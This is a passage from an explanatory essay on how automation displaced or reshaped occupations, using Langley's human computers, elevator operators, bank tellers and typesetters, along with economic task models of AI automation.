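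The record is fuller for Langley, the Virginia laboratory of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which became part of NASA in 1958. Engineers there did their own calculations until 1935, when the laboratory set up a pool of five women to do them. According to a 1942 report cited in McLennan and Gainer's *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (2012), the computers did more in a morning than an engineer alone could finish in a day. Langley had 75 women computers in 1942 and had trained about 400 by 1946, though as far as the record shows it never employed that many at once. A junior computer earned $1,440 a year, while men with similar qualifications often started as junior engineers on $2,600.

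In the 1940s Langley began hiring Black women with college degrees and put them in a segregated section, the West Area Computers. They did the same work as the white computers but had to use separate toilets and dining tables. In May 1958 a memo closed the section and moved ten women to integrated branches (National Archives, *Memo from NACA Associate Director Floyd L. Thompson to all NACA Installations*). The closure is not evidence that machines had put the ten women out of work. Their former supervisor, Dorothy Vaughan, worked as a programmer until 1971.

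Others became engineers or researchers. Mary Jackson joined the section in 1951, later took engineering classes by special permission, and became NASA's first Black engineer in 1958, according to National Geographic's *NASA's West Area Computers*. Katherine Johnson calculated trajectories for the first American spaceflights. John Glenn asked for Johnson to check the electronic computer's figures before his 1962 flight, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Hidden Figures and Human Computers* (2018).

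Langley acquired an electronic computer in 1947 but was still hiring people as computers in 1967, and human computing continued there into the 1970s. One likely reason for this overlap of more than 20 years is that calculation was only the middle part of the job. The women also read pressure measurements off photographic film from wind tunnels and plotted the results on graph paper, and early electronic computers did neither. In 1947, Turing predicted that people would keep reading values off curves and punching them on cards until someone built devices to do it.

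These cases show that some human computers moved into better work, but not how many ended up worse off. No national count of the occupation seems to exist. The surviving numbers cover single projects, and some count people trained while others count people employed. The recorded careers are mostly of women who stayed and did well. The Tables Project lost its WPA funding in 1943 and shrank. Some of its remaining members moved to the National Bureau of Standards in Washington in 1948, but little is known about what the hundreds of others did next. The war had created many of the jobs, so some would have disappeared in peacetime anyway.

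### Why more calculation did not mean more jobs

Demand for calculation rose as sharply as its price fell. The Computer History Museum suggests that ENIAC may have done more calculation in its ten years than all of humanity had done before. Nordhaus links the fall in price to businesses' rapidly growing use of computers relative to their output, as one would expect if demand was elastic.

In weaving, similar growth in demand created jobs because each additional loom needed some of a weaver's time, but once a program and its data were in a computer, running a loop a million times took no more human work than running it once. In the employment formula, s had reached 1 for the arithmetic, and at that value no elasticity of demand can save any jobs. A typical computer of the 1960s worked about 2.9 million times as fast as a person, so if people had still had to do one operation in every million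 by hand, each machine would have kept about three of them constantly busy. They would also have slowed the machine down badly, which gave engineers a strong reason to remove any such step.

People still chose problems, wrote programs, prepared data and checked results. The amount of this work depended much more on how many different problems people wanted to solve than on how much arithmetic each one took. Turing expected ACE, the machine he was designing, to do the work of about 10,000 human computers, mostly on problems too large for anyone to have attempted by hand. He predicted that it would need "a great number of mathematicians of ability" and that large-scale hand computing would die out.

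Turing thought people would keep doing small calculations, such as putting values into a formula. They did until the 1970s, when cheap electronic calculators took over this work and also made most printed tables unnecessary. Fast mental arithmetic now survives mainly as a competitive skill.

Turing thought machines could displace programmers too. He argued that as soon as any technique became routine, someone could write instructions for a machine to do it. AI has since extended this process to programming and to mathematics itself. Turing thought programmers might resist by surrounding their work with mystery and making excuses in "well chosen gibberish".

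## Elevator operators, from 1900 to the 1970s

Automatic elevators still needed someone to choose the floor, whereas electronic computers replaced human computers by doing all of their arithmetic. Passengers could choose the floor themselves by pressing a button, so buildings no longer had to pay operators. Elevator operator is the only occupation in Bessen's count that automation eliminated. Push-button elevators date from the 1890s, yet the United States still had 37,000 operators in 1970.

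### What an operator did

Around 1900, an elevator operator started the car, controlled its speed, tried to stop it level with the floor, and opened and closed the doors by hand. Operators also decided which calls to answer. When the car was full, they could pass the people waiting and go straight to the lobby.

Elevator operators in large buildings worked to a timetable. A 1927 newspaper report, archived on Papers Past, describes an office building on lower Broadway where cars left the ground floor every 30 seconds. Operators started up when a white light came on and down when a red one did, while a supervisor, the "starter", watched dials showing each car's position.

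Engineers automated these tasks one at a time. The dates below come mainly from *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray in the trade magazine Elevator World; *Company Centenary*, the Otis Elevator Company's own history; and *The Evolution of Elevators*, by the Otis engineer Stephen Nichols.

| Operator's task | What took it over | When |
|---|---|---|
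| Driving a slow car to the chosen floor | Push buttons and automatic stopping | 1890s |
| Levelling the car at the floor | Self-levelling motor | 1915, in general use from the early 1920s |
| Slowing and stopping a fast car, answering calls in order | Signal control and collective control | 1924 to 1926 |
| Opening and closing doors | Powered doors | Partly in the 1920s, fully in 1948 |
| Keeping several cars spaced out | Electronic group control | About 1950 |
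| Judging when the car was full | Load sensors | By 1953 |
| Reassuring and directing passengers | Recorded voices | 1954 and 1955 |

### Why small buildings came first

In an 1891 design by Andrew Coyle of Washington, a passenger pressed a floor's button once, and the car went there and stopped. A switch under the car's floor disconnected the landing buttons while anyone was inside, so nobody else could move the car. Elevator World explains that this limited the elevator to one passenger or group at a time. Another inventor, Cyprien Mailloux, designed a system for "unskilled persons" in private houses. It would not run unless every landing door was shut, so one person who forgot to close a door could stop the elevator for everybody.

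These inconveniences were small in a house, but they would have made push-button elevators unworkable in an office building where hundreds of people arrived within a few minutes of each other. The elevators also stopped accurately only at fairly low speeds.

Owners of small buildings also had more to gain from automation. An Otis employee calculated in 1927 that two apartment-house elevators running day and night needed four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year. Operators in such buildings spent much of their time waiting, so their wages were high per ride, whereas an operator in a busy office tower carried a full car every few minutes. Elevators therefore became automatic in small buildings first, while AT&T had started automating with its largest telephone exchanges.

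### Faster cars that still had operators

With Otis's signal control of 1924, the operator pressed buttons for the floors passengers asked for, worked the doors and started the car. The machinery slowed the car, stopped it level with the floor and answered calls from the landings. Popular Science reported in 1931 that Otis had first developed the system for slow, operatorless elevators in apartment houses, then adapted it for tall buildings.

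Operators had struggled to read the floor numbers as they blurred past, which limited a car's speed. According to Otis, signal control could stop a car accurately from twice the speed an operator could manage, which made taller buildings economical. Partial automation may therefore have created jobs for operators, since every car in the new skyscrapers still needed one. The U.S. Census Bureau recorded 41,000 operators in 1920 and 87,000 in 1940. But Otis also sold signal control as a way to need fewer elevators and attendants, and the construction boom of the 1920s would have created many of these jobs anyway.

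In May 1925, Otis engineers applied for a patent on a version that needed no operator. This "collective control" stored several calls, so a car carrying someone down from the eighth floor would also stop for people waiting on the fifth and third. The system suited apartment houses and other buildings with light traffic, but passengers still had to open and close the doors themselves. Powered doors were available, but Gray suspects they did not yet seem safe enough without an operator.

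In an advertisement for signal control, the Otis Elevator Company told customers that buildings with heavy traffic needed full-time attendants "to prevent overcrowded cars" and to get people on and off promptly. As late as May 1950, an Otis construction supervisor called operatorless elevators impractical in busy offices. He proposed instead that operators run the cars from the lobby using closed-circuit television, as Gray describes in Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*.

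Later that year, the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas became the first office building to open with modern operatorless elevators. The California Company Building in New Orleans followed a few months later, according to the Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011). When one of its cars left the ground floor, another started down from the top, so the control system did the job of the starter and the signal lights. A similar system in an insurance building in Evanston, Illinois, favoured upward trips in the morning and downward trips at closing time. Time's *Goods & Services* reported Otis's view that self-service was practical in busy office buildings for the first time.

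### Fear and the 1945 strike

A popular account instead blames the delay on public fear, which it says held back a working technology for 50 years. In the radio reporter Steve Henn's telling, *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, the driverless elevator arrived in 1900 and people hated it. In 1945 a strike by New York's operators brought the city to a halt, building owners demanded a change, and manufacturers used advertising and recorded voices to win passengers over.

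Miller (2026) had also told this story, but after looking into it concluded in *The 25-Year Elevator Gap* that it is "not quite true". Miller counts 25 years between the first elevator that could run itself and the first office tower that used one, and denies that the strike closed the gap. Twenty-five years is a fairer measure than 50, because the elevator of 1900 could not have served an office tower.

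Passengers' fear kept some operators in work after the technology was ready. Gray told Henn that people would walk into a car, see no operator and walk straight out. In Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, Gray quotes a 1954 New Yorker article reporting that most elevators in big new buildings were automatic, but operators would run them until the owners thought tenants were brave enough to press the buttons.

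Fear explains much less of the delay before 1950. In the 1920s some busy buildings installed "dual control", which let an operator run the elevator during the morning, noon and evening rush hours and passengers run it themselves the rest of the time. Otis later offered apartment houses a similar option, with attendants only by day. Owners kept operators for the hours when traffic was heavy. If fear had been the main obstacle, they would hardly have removed the operator when passengers were most likely to be riding alone.

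People also got used to automatic elevators fairly quickly. In 1956 and 1957 the Otis engineer John Persohn timed the morning rush in a Houston insurance building that had opened in 1952. Elevator World's *Elevator Passenger Transfer Time Study* summarizes the results. If N passengers board at the ground floor and the car makes S stops to let them off, the total time spent unloading in a well-filled car is roughly:

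T = K × N × S

Persohn found that K was 0.22 seconds, about a third of the value engineers used when planning elevators with attendants. Sixteen passengers getting off at five floors would take about 18 seconds by Persohn's figure and about 53 by the older one. The cars could hold 26 people, but Persohn never saw more than 22 in one, and passengers usually preferred to wait once about 16 had boarded. These passengers did not need an attendant to hurry them along, but Persohn studied only one building, where staff earned extra holiday for punctuality, and did not time any elevators with attendants.

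The strike was as disruptive as the popular account suggests. On 24 September 1945, 11,000 operators and maintenance workers walked out of 975 Manhattan office buildings, according to the Timaru Herald's *Liftmen Strike* (1945). The union's history, SEIU 32BJ's *Our History*, reports that about 1.5 million people stayed away from work. Many of them were refusing to cross a picket line, so automatic elevators would not have kept all of them at work. Parziale (2021) treats the strike as an example of the sympathy action common in that year's strike wave. The strike lasted six days and ended with a ten-year peace agreement.

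But New York had already had a longer elevator strike. Time reported a few years later that many buildings went without elevators for 15 days in March 1936. Owners kept employing operators after that strike. When the Woolworth Building modernized its elevators in 1947, two years after the second strike, it installed signal control, which still needed operators. The first operatorless office buildings then opened in Dallas and New Orleans.

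The strike probably made owners keener to replace their operators. The Otis Elevator Company promised in one advertisement that its elevators were "independent of personnel troubles or labour shortages". But the timing of the switch to automatic elevators fits the technology and the building cycle better than it fits the strike. Few owners bought elevators during the Depression and the war, and Otis's orders in 1946 were 42% above the previous peak, in 1929. By 1950 Otis had a system that could handle office crowds, and there were many new buildings to install it in.

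### What a building saved

Automatic elevators were an easy choice for a new building because, according to Time, they cost only 2½% more to install than elevators with operators. Converting an existing building cost far more. The Empire State Building had 74 elevators and 100 operators in 1963, when its management decided to make 58 of the elevators automatic for $2 million. Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963) reports that the management planned to dismiss 65 operators and expected to recover the cost within five years.

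Recovering $2 million in five years takes savings of $400,000 a year, or about $6,900 per converted car. The payback period is the extra cost divided by the yearly saving:

| | Extra cost per car | Saved per car per year | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting an old elevator | $34,500 | $6,900 | 5 years |
| Choosing automatic control for a new one | $840 | $6,900 | about 6 weeks |

The second row assumes that a new elevator costs about as much as a conversion. Even if it cost three times as much, the payback period would be under five months. The payback period would also be about five months if wages were $2,000 per car, the 1927 figure, and the $840 stayed the same.

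The Empire State figures work out to a saving of about $6,150 for each dismissed operator, presumably including benefits. That is about six times the 1927 allowance of $1,000, so rising pay must have made conversion more attractive. But owners also had a reason to wait, because elevator machinery lasted a long time. In 1947 the Woolworth Building replaced only its elevator controls and kept the original machines, which were 35 years old. An owner with signal control in good order could put off conversion until the elevators needed work anyway.

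This fits the census counts, which fell slowly at first and then much faster:

| Year | Elevator operators in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 13,000 |
| 1910 | 25,000 |
| 1920 | 41,000 |
| 1930 | 68,000 |
| 1940 | 87,000 |
| 1950 | 97,000 |
| 1960 | 77,000 |
| 1970 | 37,000 |

The number of elevator operators fell by roughly a fifth in the 1950s, when most of the automatic elevators were going into new buildings, and by half in the 1960s. A change of definition accounts for about 3,000 of the drop between 1950 and 1960.

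The number of elevator operators fell faster in New York than in the country as a whole. The union leader Thomas Shortman estimated that the city had 35,000 in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, a fall of 71% in 13 years, while the national count took 20 years to fall by about 60%. Union contracts could have slowed the change by making dismissals harder, or sped it up by raising the wages that owners would save. Since the number fell so quickly in a city with a strong union, contracts probably did not delay the change much there.

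### Why no job was left

Passengers press an automatic elevator's buttons themselves, so the building doesn't have to pay anyone to do it. A power loom, by contrast, still needed a paid worker nearby to mend broken threads. More elevator rides bring more passengers to press the buttons, so even a huge increase in travel creates no work for attendants. In the employment formula, s is therefore 1 for the building's paid labour, although a person still performs one of the tasks.

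Passengers took on very little extra work when automatic elevators replaced operators. They had always had to tell the operator their floor, and pressing a button took no more effort. In early automatic elevators, they also had to open and close the doors of both the car and the shaft, but powered doors later removed that work. By contrast, households that took over the laundress's job had to do hours of washing.

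Different workers took over a few of the operator's other duties. By 1963 some new apartment buildings in New York had cameras in their elevators and screens for the doorman to watch. Some women refused to enter an empty car and waited until half a dozen people were inside. They seem to have feared other passengers more than the machine. A doorman watching the screen could provide some of the protection an operator had given, without riding in the car.

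### The last operators

Some buildings kept their operators for decades. In a 1981 essay in The Christian Science Monitor, a tenant describes losing one of two operators because an elevator was being converted to run automatically. The other operator, who had run the neighbouring elevator for almost 30 years, would keep running it until workers finished the conversion.

Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* describes several remaining operators. A 1926 elevator at the Young Quinlan building in Minneapolis still has manual controls, so it needs an operator, who works from Tuesday to Thursday. At the Churchill Downs racecourse in Kentucky, attendants give directions and discreetly check visitors' wristbands. New York's transit authority kept operators in five of its deepest subway stations, and people protested when it announced plans to reassign about two dozen of them.

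## Occupations since 1950 and why few disappeared

Bessen found that automation eliminated only one of 271 occupations between 1950 and 2010, the elevator operator. Machines took over a great deal of work in that period, but nearly always only part of the work in any one occupation. His count is good evidence that automation seldom eliminates a large occupation completely. It is much weaker evidence about small occupations, and it leaves out human computers.

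### How the count works

Bessen checked which detailed occupations from the 1950 census still existed in 2010, using a University of Minnesota database that matches old census categories to newer ones. Statisticians merge an occupation into a broader group once it becomes too small, so he examined every 1950 occupation that had been renamed or merged. He then judged why the missing occupations had disappeared.

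Many of the occupations that disappeared did so for reasons other than automation. Boardinghouse keepers lost their customers, though no machine did their work. Telegraph operators disappeared because the telegraph became obsolete. The paper does not list the occupations that disappeared or give a cause for each, so readers cannot check most of these judgements.

### What the count leaves out

Bessen's count gives every occupation the same weight, however many people it employed. *False Alarmism* (Atkinson and Wu, 2017), a study for a think tank that wants governments to speed up technological change, puts the number of elevator operators in 1950 at about 114,000, somewhat above the Census Bureau's 97,000. It reports that in the 1940s alone the number of farm labourers fell by 557,000 and the number of private household workers by 452,000. Bessen's count would not include losses on that scale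 as long as the occupation survived.

Broad categories also hide the loss of specialised jobs. In 1939 record factories employed needle lacquerers, matrix-bath attendants and sieve gyrators, who sifted the shellac for the discs. These jobs were too small for the census to list separately. Tens of thousands of boys and young men once set up the pins in bowling alleys, until the manufacturer AMF developed a machine to do it in the 1940s. Automation displaced these pinsetters as thoroughly as it displaced elevator operators. Pinsetters do not appear in Bessen's count, so the census presumably put them in a broader category, and it probably did the same with human computers.

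An occupation also counts as surviving even if nearly all its jobs disappear. About 99% of telephone operators' jobs have gone since the 1970s, but official statistics still list the occupation. A few buildings still employ elevator operators. Whether an occupation has "disappeared" therefore depends partly on when statisticians stop listing it separately.

It can be just as difficult to decide why an occupation shrank. Telegraph operators, whose number fell by 18,376 in the 1940s, are one doubtful case, and film projectionists are another. The number of projectionists peaked at 31,000 in 1940, then fell as television drew audiences away, which is obsolescence. From the 1970s, cinemas with several screens let one projectionist manage several projectors, which is closer to automation. Atkinson and Wu attribute the loss of household workers whose employers bought vacuum cleaners and washing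 machines to technology, but by Bessen's definitions much of that loss was self-service. Atkinson and Wu admit that such coding is "clearly a judgement call".

### Changes in the size of occupations

An alternative is to measure how much the mix of occupations changes, whether or not any disappear. Atkinson and Wu did this with census data back to 1850. For each decade, they calculated how far every occupation's growth differed from the growth of total employment. With L₀ and L₁ as an occupation's jobs at the start and end of the decade, and g as the growth rate of all employment, their measure of churn is:

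churn = Σ |L₁ − (1 + g)L₀| / ΣL₀

If an occupation with 1,000 jobs grows by 4% while total employment grows by 10%, it has 60 fewer jobs than if it had kept pace, so it adds 60 to the top of the fraction. Atkinson and Wu calculated churn with two sets of occupational categories:

| Period | 1950 categories | 2010 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1850s and 1860s, per decade | over 50% | no figure |
| 1960s | over 25% | 46% |
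| 2000s | 14% | 18% |
| 2010 to 2015 | 6% | 10% |

They conclude that churn had fallen to the lowest level since at least 1850. The last row makes the drop look larger than it was, because it covers only five years. Doubling its figures gives about 12% and 20%, and the 20% is no lower than the matching figure for the 2000s. But with either set of categories, churn was clearly lower after 2000 than in the 1960s, partly because farming had fewer workers left to lose. Changes in farm jobs made up a third of all churn in the first decade of the 20th century and less than 3% after the 1970s.

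Employment can shift greatly between occupations even when the list of occupations stays fairly stable. Professional, managerial, clerical, sales and service workers (excluding household servants) grew from 24% of American employment in 1910 to 75% in 2000.

Most of the growth was in occupations that already existed. By Atkinson and Wu's coding, technology directly eliminated more jobs than it created in every decade from 1850 to 2010. They argue that employment grew anyway because higher productivity raised incomes. In their account, people spent the extra money on other goods and services, which created jobs for cashiers, nurses, doctors and others.

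### Bank tellers and cash machines

Bessen gives several examples of occupations that grew while machines took over some of their tasks. Barcode scanners cut the time cashiers spent on each checkout by 18 to 19%, but the number of cashiers still rose. His best-known example is the bank teller.

Chemical Bank installed the first American cash machine on Long Island in 1969, according to Conversable Economist (2015). In 1977 Citibank spent $50 million on the machines, but most people at one branch in Queens still preferred to queue for a teller, according to a newspaper report cited by Oks. The United States had about 100,000 machines by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015.

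ATMs dispensed cash and took deposits, which were among a teller's most common tasks, but they could not meet all the needs of customers such as small businesses. Bessen (2015) explains that banks began to value tellers more for getting to know these customers and selling them other services. Because branches were cheaper to run, banks could also open more of them to compete for customers.

Between 1988 and 2004, by Bessen's figures, the average number of tellers in an urban branch fell from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Together these changes give:

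13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93

Urban branches therefore employed about 7% fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988. The loss would have been 35% if banks had opened no new branches. The claim that teller jobs grew is based on Bessen's calculation that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers rose by 2.0% a year after 2000.

Cheaper branches caused only part of the expansion. American law had restricted where banks could open branches, and governments relaxed the rules over several decades. *The Decline of Bank Branching* (2025), by Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, calls this deregulation the main driver of the industry's restructuring in those years. If so, tellers kept their jobs partly because the law happened to change as cash machines spread, and the case is weaker evidence that automation itself increased demand for tellers.

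### Tellers after 2010

Two official surveys show what happened next to teller employment. The larger figures come from a survey of employers and include part-time staff. They appear in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*, in its 2002 and 2011 editions, and in a report by CU Times (2024), a trade paper for credit unions. The smaller figures come from a survey of households and cover only full-time tellers. They appear in *Employed full time*, a table in FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

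| Year | All tellers | Full-time tellers |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 526,750 | 279,000 |
| 2007 | 607,960 | 342,000 |
| 2011 | 544,150 | 283,000 |
| 2023 | 340,820 | 163,000 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | 183,000 |

The 2025 figure for all tellers comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections, a slightly different series. Teller jobs fell 44% between 2007 and 2023. The decline has since slowed or paused, but the Bureau expects them to fall another 13% by 2035. Even so, it projects about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace tellers who retire or move to other work.

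In the household survey, the number of full-time tellers rose by 1.9% a year from 2000 to 2010, which matches Bessen's growth rate. But by 2016, when he revised the paper, the number had fallen to 235,000, below the 274,000 of 2000.

The number of bank branches began to fall at about the same time. It peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and had fallen by roughly 20,000, or a little over a fifth, by 2023, according to *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025). The number of tellers fell by 37% between 2011 and 2023, so the remaining branches must also have employed fewer tellers, by about a fifth on average. This comparison is approximate because the teller figures include credit unions and the branch figures do not, but it suggests that branch closures account for only about half of the lost jobs.

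Banks were therefore still reducing the number of tellers per branch, as they had in the 1990s, but new branches no longer offset the cuts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects further reductions from cash machines that can issue debit cards and from video kiosks that let one teller serve customers at several branches.

There is good evidence that online and mobile banking caused many of the closures. Narayanan and colleagues compared branches of the same bank in the same year and found that the bank was more likely to close those in areas with well-educated residents who owned shares, the sort of people who take up digital banking early. Phone location data show that these residents visited branches less often. They also moved their savings more readily to get better interest rates, which made them less profitable. In the most recent years, banks closed about 5% of branches a year in the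 areas where residents were most sensitive to interest rates and less than 2% where they were least sensitive.

Besides smartphones, very low interest rates after the 2008 financial crisis contributed to branch closures. Banks could earn less from deposits, so the branches that collected them became less valuable. The pandemic then kept customers at home, and banks closed more than 4,000 branches in 2020.

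Bank branches in the United States could still become much rarer, since the Netherlands has lost 85% of its own. But the American decline is uneven. NCRC, a group that campaigns for fair access to banking, reports in *Bank branch trends for 2026 (2nd quarter)* that Dallas, Atlanta, Miami and several other southern cities gained branches over the previous year.

People still cite bank tellers as proof that automation does not destroy jobs. US vice president J. D. Vance told an interviewer that the country has more tellers now than when the cash machine was invented. Oks replies that it has far fewer. Vance may be literally right, because a University of Michigan case study puts the number at just under 300,000 in 1970, below the 2025 figure. But the same study gives about 600,000 for 2010, so a comparison with 1970 leaves out the large fall since 2010.

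The teller case supports a narrower lesson, that a machine can do much of an occupation's work for decades without reducing the number of jobs, as long as customers still need the rest of the work and the industry is expanding. Neither condition is permanent, so tellers remained vulnerable to later technology even though their jobs had survived an earlier one.

### Typesetters and graphic designers

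Cash machines took over only part of the teller's work, and tellers kept the rest. Desktop publishing software instead moved the typesetter's work to graphic designers, who could make a change on their own screens more easily than explain it to someone else. Employers then needed more designers and fewer typesetters.

A model in Bessen's paper shows what determines who gains and who loses in such cases. Suppose a publisher pays designers and typesetters, and software makes designers 1% more productive. Let S be the designers' share of the wage bill, ε the elasticity of demand for printed pages, and σ (sigma) the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily the publisher shifts work to whichever occupation becomes cheaper. With wages fixed, the percentage changes in jobs are:

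- designers: σ − 1 + S(ε − σ)
- typesetters: S(ε − σ)

Bessen's published version divides the last term by ε, because it leaves out the extra output from changes in hiring. This changes the term's size but not its sign.

With invented values of σ = 3, ε = 1.5 and S = 0.4, designers' jobs rise by 1.4% and typesetters' jobs fall by 0.6%. Typesetters lose jobs even though demand for pages is elastic, because the publisher moves work to designers faster than sales grow. If the two occupations earn the same wage, total employment rises by S(ε − 1), or 0.2%. The value of σ affects only how the jobs are divided, not this total.

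Bessen reports that by 2015 the typical designer's pay had been stagnant for 30 years, while the top tenth of designers, who had often taught themselves web and mobile design, did much better.

### Computer use and job growth since 1980

To see how common such shifts were, Bessen followed 317 occupations from 1980 to 2013. He roughly measured how far computers had automated each occupation by the share of its workers who used a computer at work. An occupation with the average share, 42%, grew about 1.7 percentage points a year faster than one with no computer users, after allowing for how easily employers could move the work abroad.

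This estimate leaves out any harm to other occupations. Bessen added a measure of computer use across each industry and found that occupations grew more slowly when other workers in their industry used computers more. With this effect included, the net gain was only 0.45% a year, or about 16% over the 33 years. That may still be too high, since two other versions of the calculation gave 0.11% and 0.13%, neither distinguishable from zero. For the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, where only 17% of workers used computers, the net effect was a loss of 0.43% a year.

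These results are evidence against the idea that computers were causing large overall job losses before 2013, but they do not prove that computers created jobs. Well-paid occupations and those that needed a degree adopted computers most, and they might have grown quickly anyway. Bessen found that computer use in one decade predicted job growth in the next, while job growth did not predict later computer use. This makes it less likely that occupations adopted computers because they were already growing. Something else could still have caused both the computer use and the job growth, and he describes the analysis as "not strictly causal".

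The method is also poorly suited to finding total displacement. It measures workers' computer use, so it can miss machines that customers use instead of dealing with a worker. Bessen dropped 24 occupations that did not appear in the data for every year, which would include any that had disappeared. They accounted for less than 3% of the sample in any year, so omitting them probably made little difference to the averages. But a search for occupations that computers had eliminated would have to start with them.

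## Which conditions separated the total cases from the partial ones

Counts of occupations show that automation seldom eliminated one completely, but they don't explain why it eliminated some but not others. In the cases from weaving to banking, the old kind of worker disappeared when machines, customers or other workers had taken over every remaining task and the work no longer earned enough to keep the old worker or animal available. Demand for the product strongly affected the number of jobs in the partial cases, but it did not prevent total displacement.

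### When a machine takes a task

Economists often model production as a set of tasks, each of which goes to whoever or whatever can do it most cheaply. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) orders these tasks from best suited to machines to best suited to people. Automation moves the line between machine and human tasks so that machines do more of them, while new work adds tasks at the human end.

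Suppose a worker earns w an hour and completes a units of a task in that time, while a machine costs r an hour and completes b units. The machine takes the task when it costs less per unit:

r/b < w/a

Displacement is total only when this holds for every task in the use, even if workers accept a lower wage w, as hand-loom weavers did. Let u be the lowest pay at which a worker stays available, which is the upkeep cost for a horse and usually more than upkeep for a person. The full condition is then r/b < u/a for every task.

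Some versions of the task model can explain how a group loses tasks, but not whether it could lose all of them. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) assume that every group of workers has some tasks that no machine and no other group can do. This guarantees that the model has a single solution in which everyone works. The assumption is reasonable for the United States from 1980 to 2016, the period they study, but it would not have been for farm horses in 1940.

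### One task that no machine can do

Suppose a workshop pays an assistant $20 an hour for an eight-hour day. The assistant tends a furnace for seven hours and spends one hour, in short stretches, signing for deliveries. A machine can tend the furnace for $50 a day, against $140 for the assistant's seven hours, but it cannot sign for deliveries. Without the machine, the owner pays $160 a day. With it, the cost depends on who deals with the deliveries:

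| Who signs for deliveries | Daily cost with the machine | What happens to the job |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant, who must wait for them all day | $50 + $160 = $210 | The owner does not buy the machine |
| The assistant, after deliveries move to a fixed hour | $50 + $20 = $70 | One hour a day remains |
| A mechanic at the next bench, who loses 1.5 hours of work at $30 an hour | $50 + $45 = $95 | The job disappears |

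In the first row, the assistant keeps the whole job because the machine cannot do one task, even though it does seven eighths of the work much more cheaply. If the assistant could do something else worth more than $50 while waiting, the owner would buy the machine and keep the assistant as well. Corn farmers in the early 1920s were in a similar position because they had to keep nearly all their horses for the jobs a tractor could not do. The elevator operator's case was closer to the mechanic's row, except that passengers took over the remaining task for free.

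*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) builds a similar distinction into a model of AI. In a weak bundle, an employer can separate the tasks, so AI does some of them and the job gets narrower. The number of jobs then falls if demand is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, the tasks have to stay together, so AI improves the work without replacing the worker. According to Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, tasks may stay together because people need to time their actions closely, because what they learn in one task helps with another, or because they answer for a result that can't be divided.

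Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that a strong bundle can preserve a senior job while eliminating the job of a less expert worker who used to do the automated task. Something like this happened at Langley, where engineers had passed their calculations to human computers. Engineering survived after electronic computers replaced the human ones.

Managers also have some choice in how they divide the remaining tasks. Autor, Levy and Murnane studied two departments of a large bank that began using digital images of cheques. Managers split the remaining tasks into narrow jobs in one department and combined them into more complex jobs in the other. Both departments used the same technology, so it cannot by itself have determined this choice.

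### When tasks depend on one another

The simple task model compares costs one task at a time, which can give the wrong answer if a mistake in one task spoils the rest. The economist Michael Kremer described such production in 1993 in the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product takes 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, about 82% of the products are good. At 95% per step, only 36% are. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

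Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers have limited time, so a machine that takes over one task lets them do the others better. In an invented example, a job has two tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it, and the value of the product is the two qualities multiplied together. A worker who divides the day evenly produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A machine then takes over the first task at a quality of 0.4, below the worker's 0.5. But the worker now has all day for the second task, so the product is worth 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

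If no machine can do the second task, the product is worth nothing without the worker, who therefore adds 0.4 instead of 0.25. Income from labour can therefore rise under partial automation. But if a second machine could do that task at a quality of 0.4, the two machines would produce 0.16 by themselves, and the worker would add only 0.24. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices that add up the automatable tasks in a job overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. The worker's protection from displacement weakens as machines get better at the remaining task. Signal control made elevators faster, but each car still needed an operator until engineers automated the rest of the operator's work.

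Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show that dependence between tasks can also work against people. They consider a chain, in which an AI system carries out several steps in a row and a person checks only the last. If the check takes t minutes, the steps succeed with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, and the person has the AI try again until the result is right, the expected human time is:

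t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Their main example has three steps. The times below treat their units as minutes:

| Step | Person working alone | AI doing this step alone, including checks | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 26.3 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 11.7 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4.4 | 90% |

If the firm assigned each step separately, it would give the first two to a person and the third to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. But if AI does all three and the person spends four minutes checking each attempt, the expected time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. AI then does two steps that a person does faster, because giving either of them back to a person would break the chain of AI steps. Comparative advantage in a single step therefore no longer predicts whether a person or AI will do it.

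The order of the steps matters too. In another of the paper's examples, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, people do all four steps, which takes 28 minutes. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both and the human time falls to about 24 minutes.

These results assume that the person notices every failure and that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. The second assumption can be relaxed in the three-step example, where the chain would still beat dividing the steps if the check took nine minutes instead of four. Unnoticed failures would change the results more, because about three attempts in four fail. Data on current AI use give the model some support. Demirer and colleagues find that AI is more likely to do a given kind of step if it also does the steps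 next to it.

Dependence between tasks also slowed AT&T's change to dial service. Feigenbaum and Gross contrast this with hybrid seed corn, which spread quickly because farmers could plant it without changing much else. Such dependence favours leaving a task with a person while people do most of the tasks around it, but favours automating it once machines do most of them. Displacement can therefore start late and then go quickly.

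### Some human input, or none

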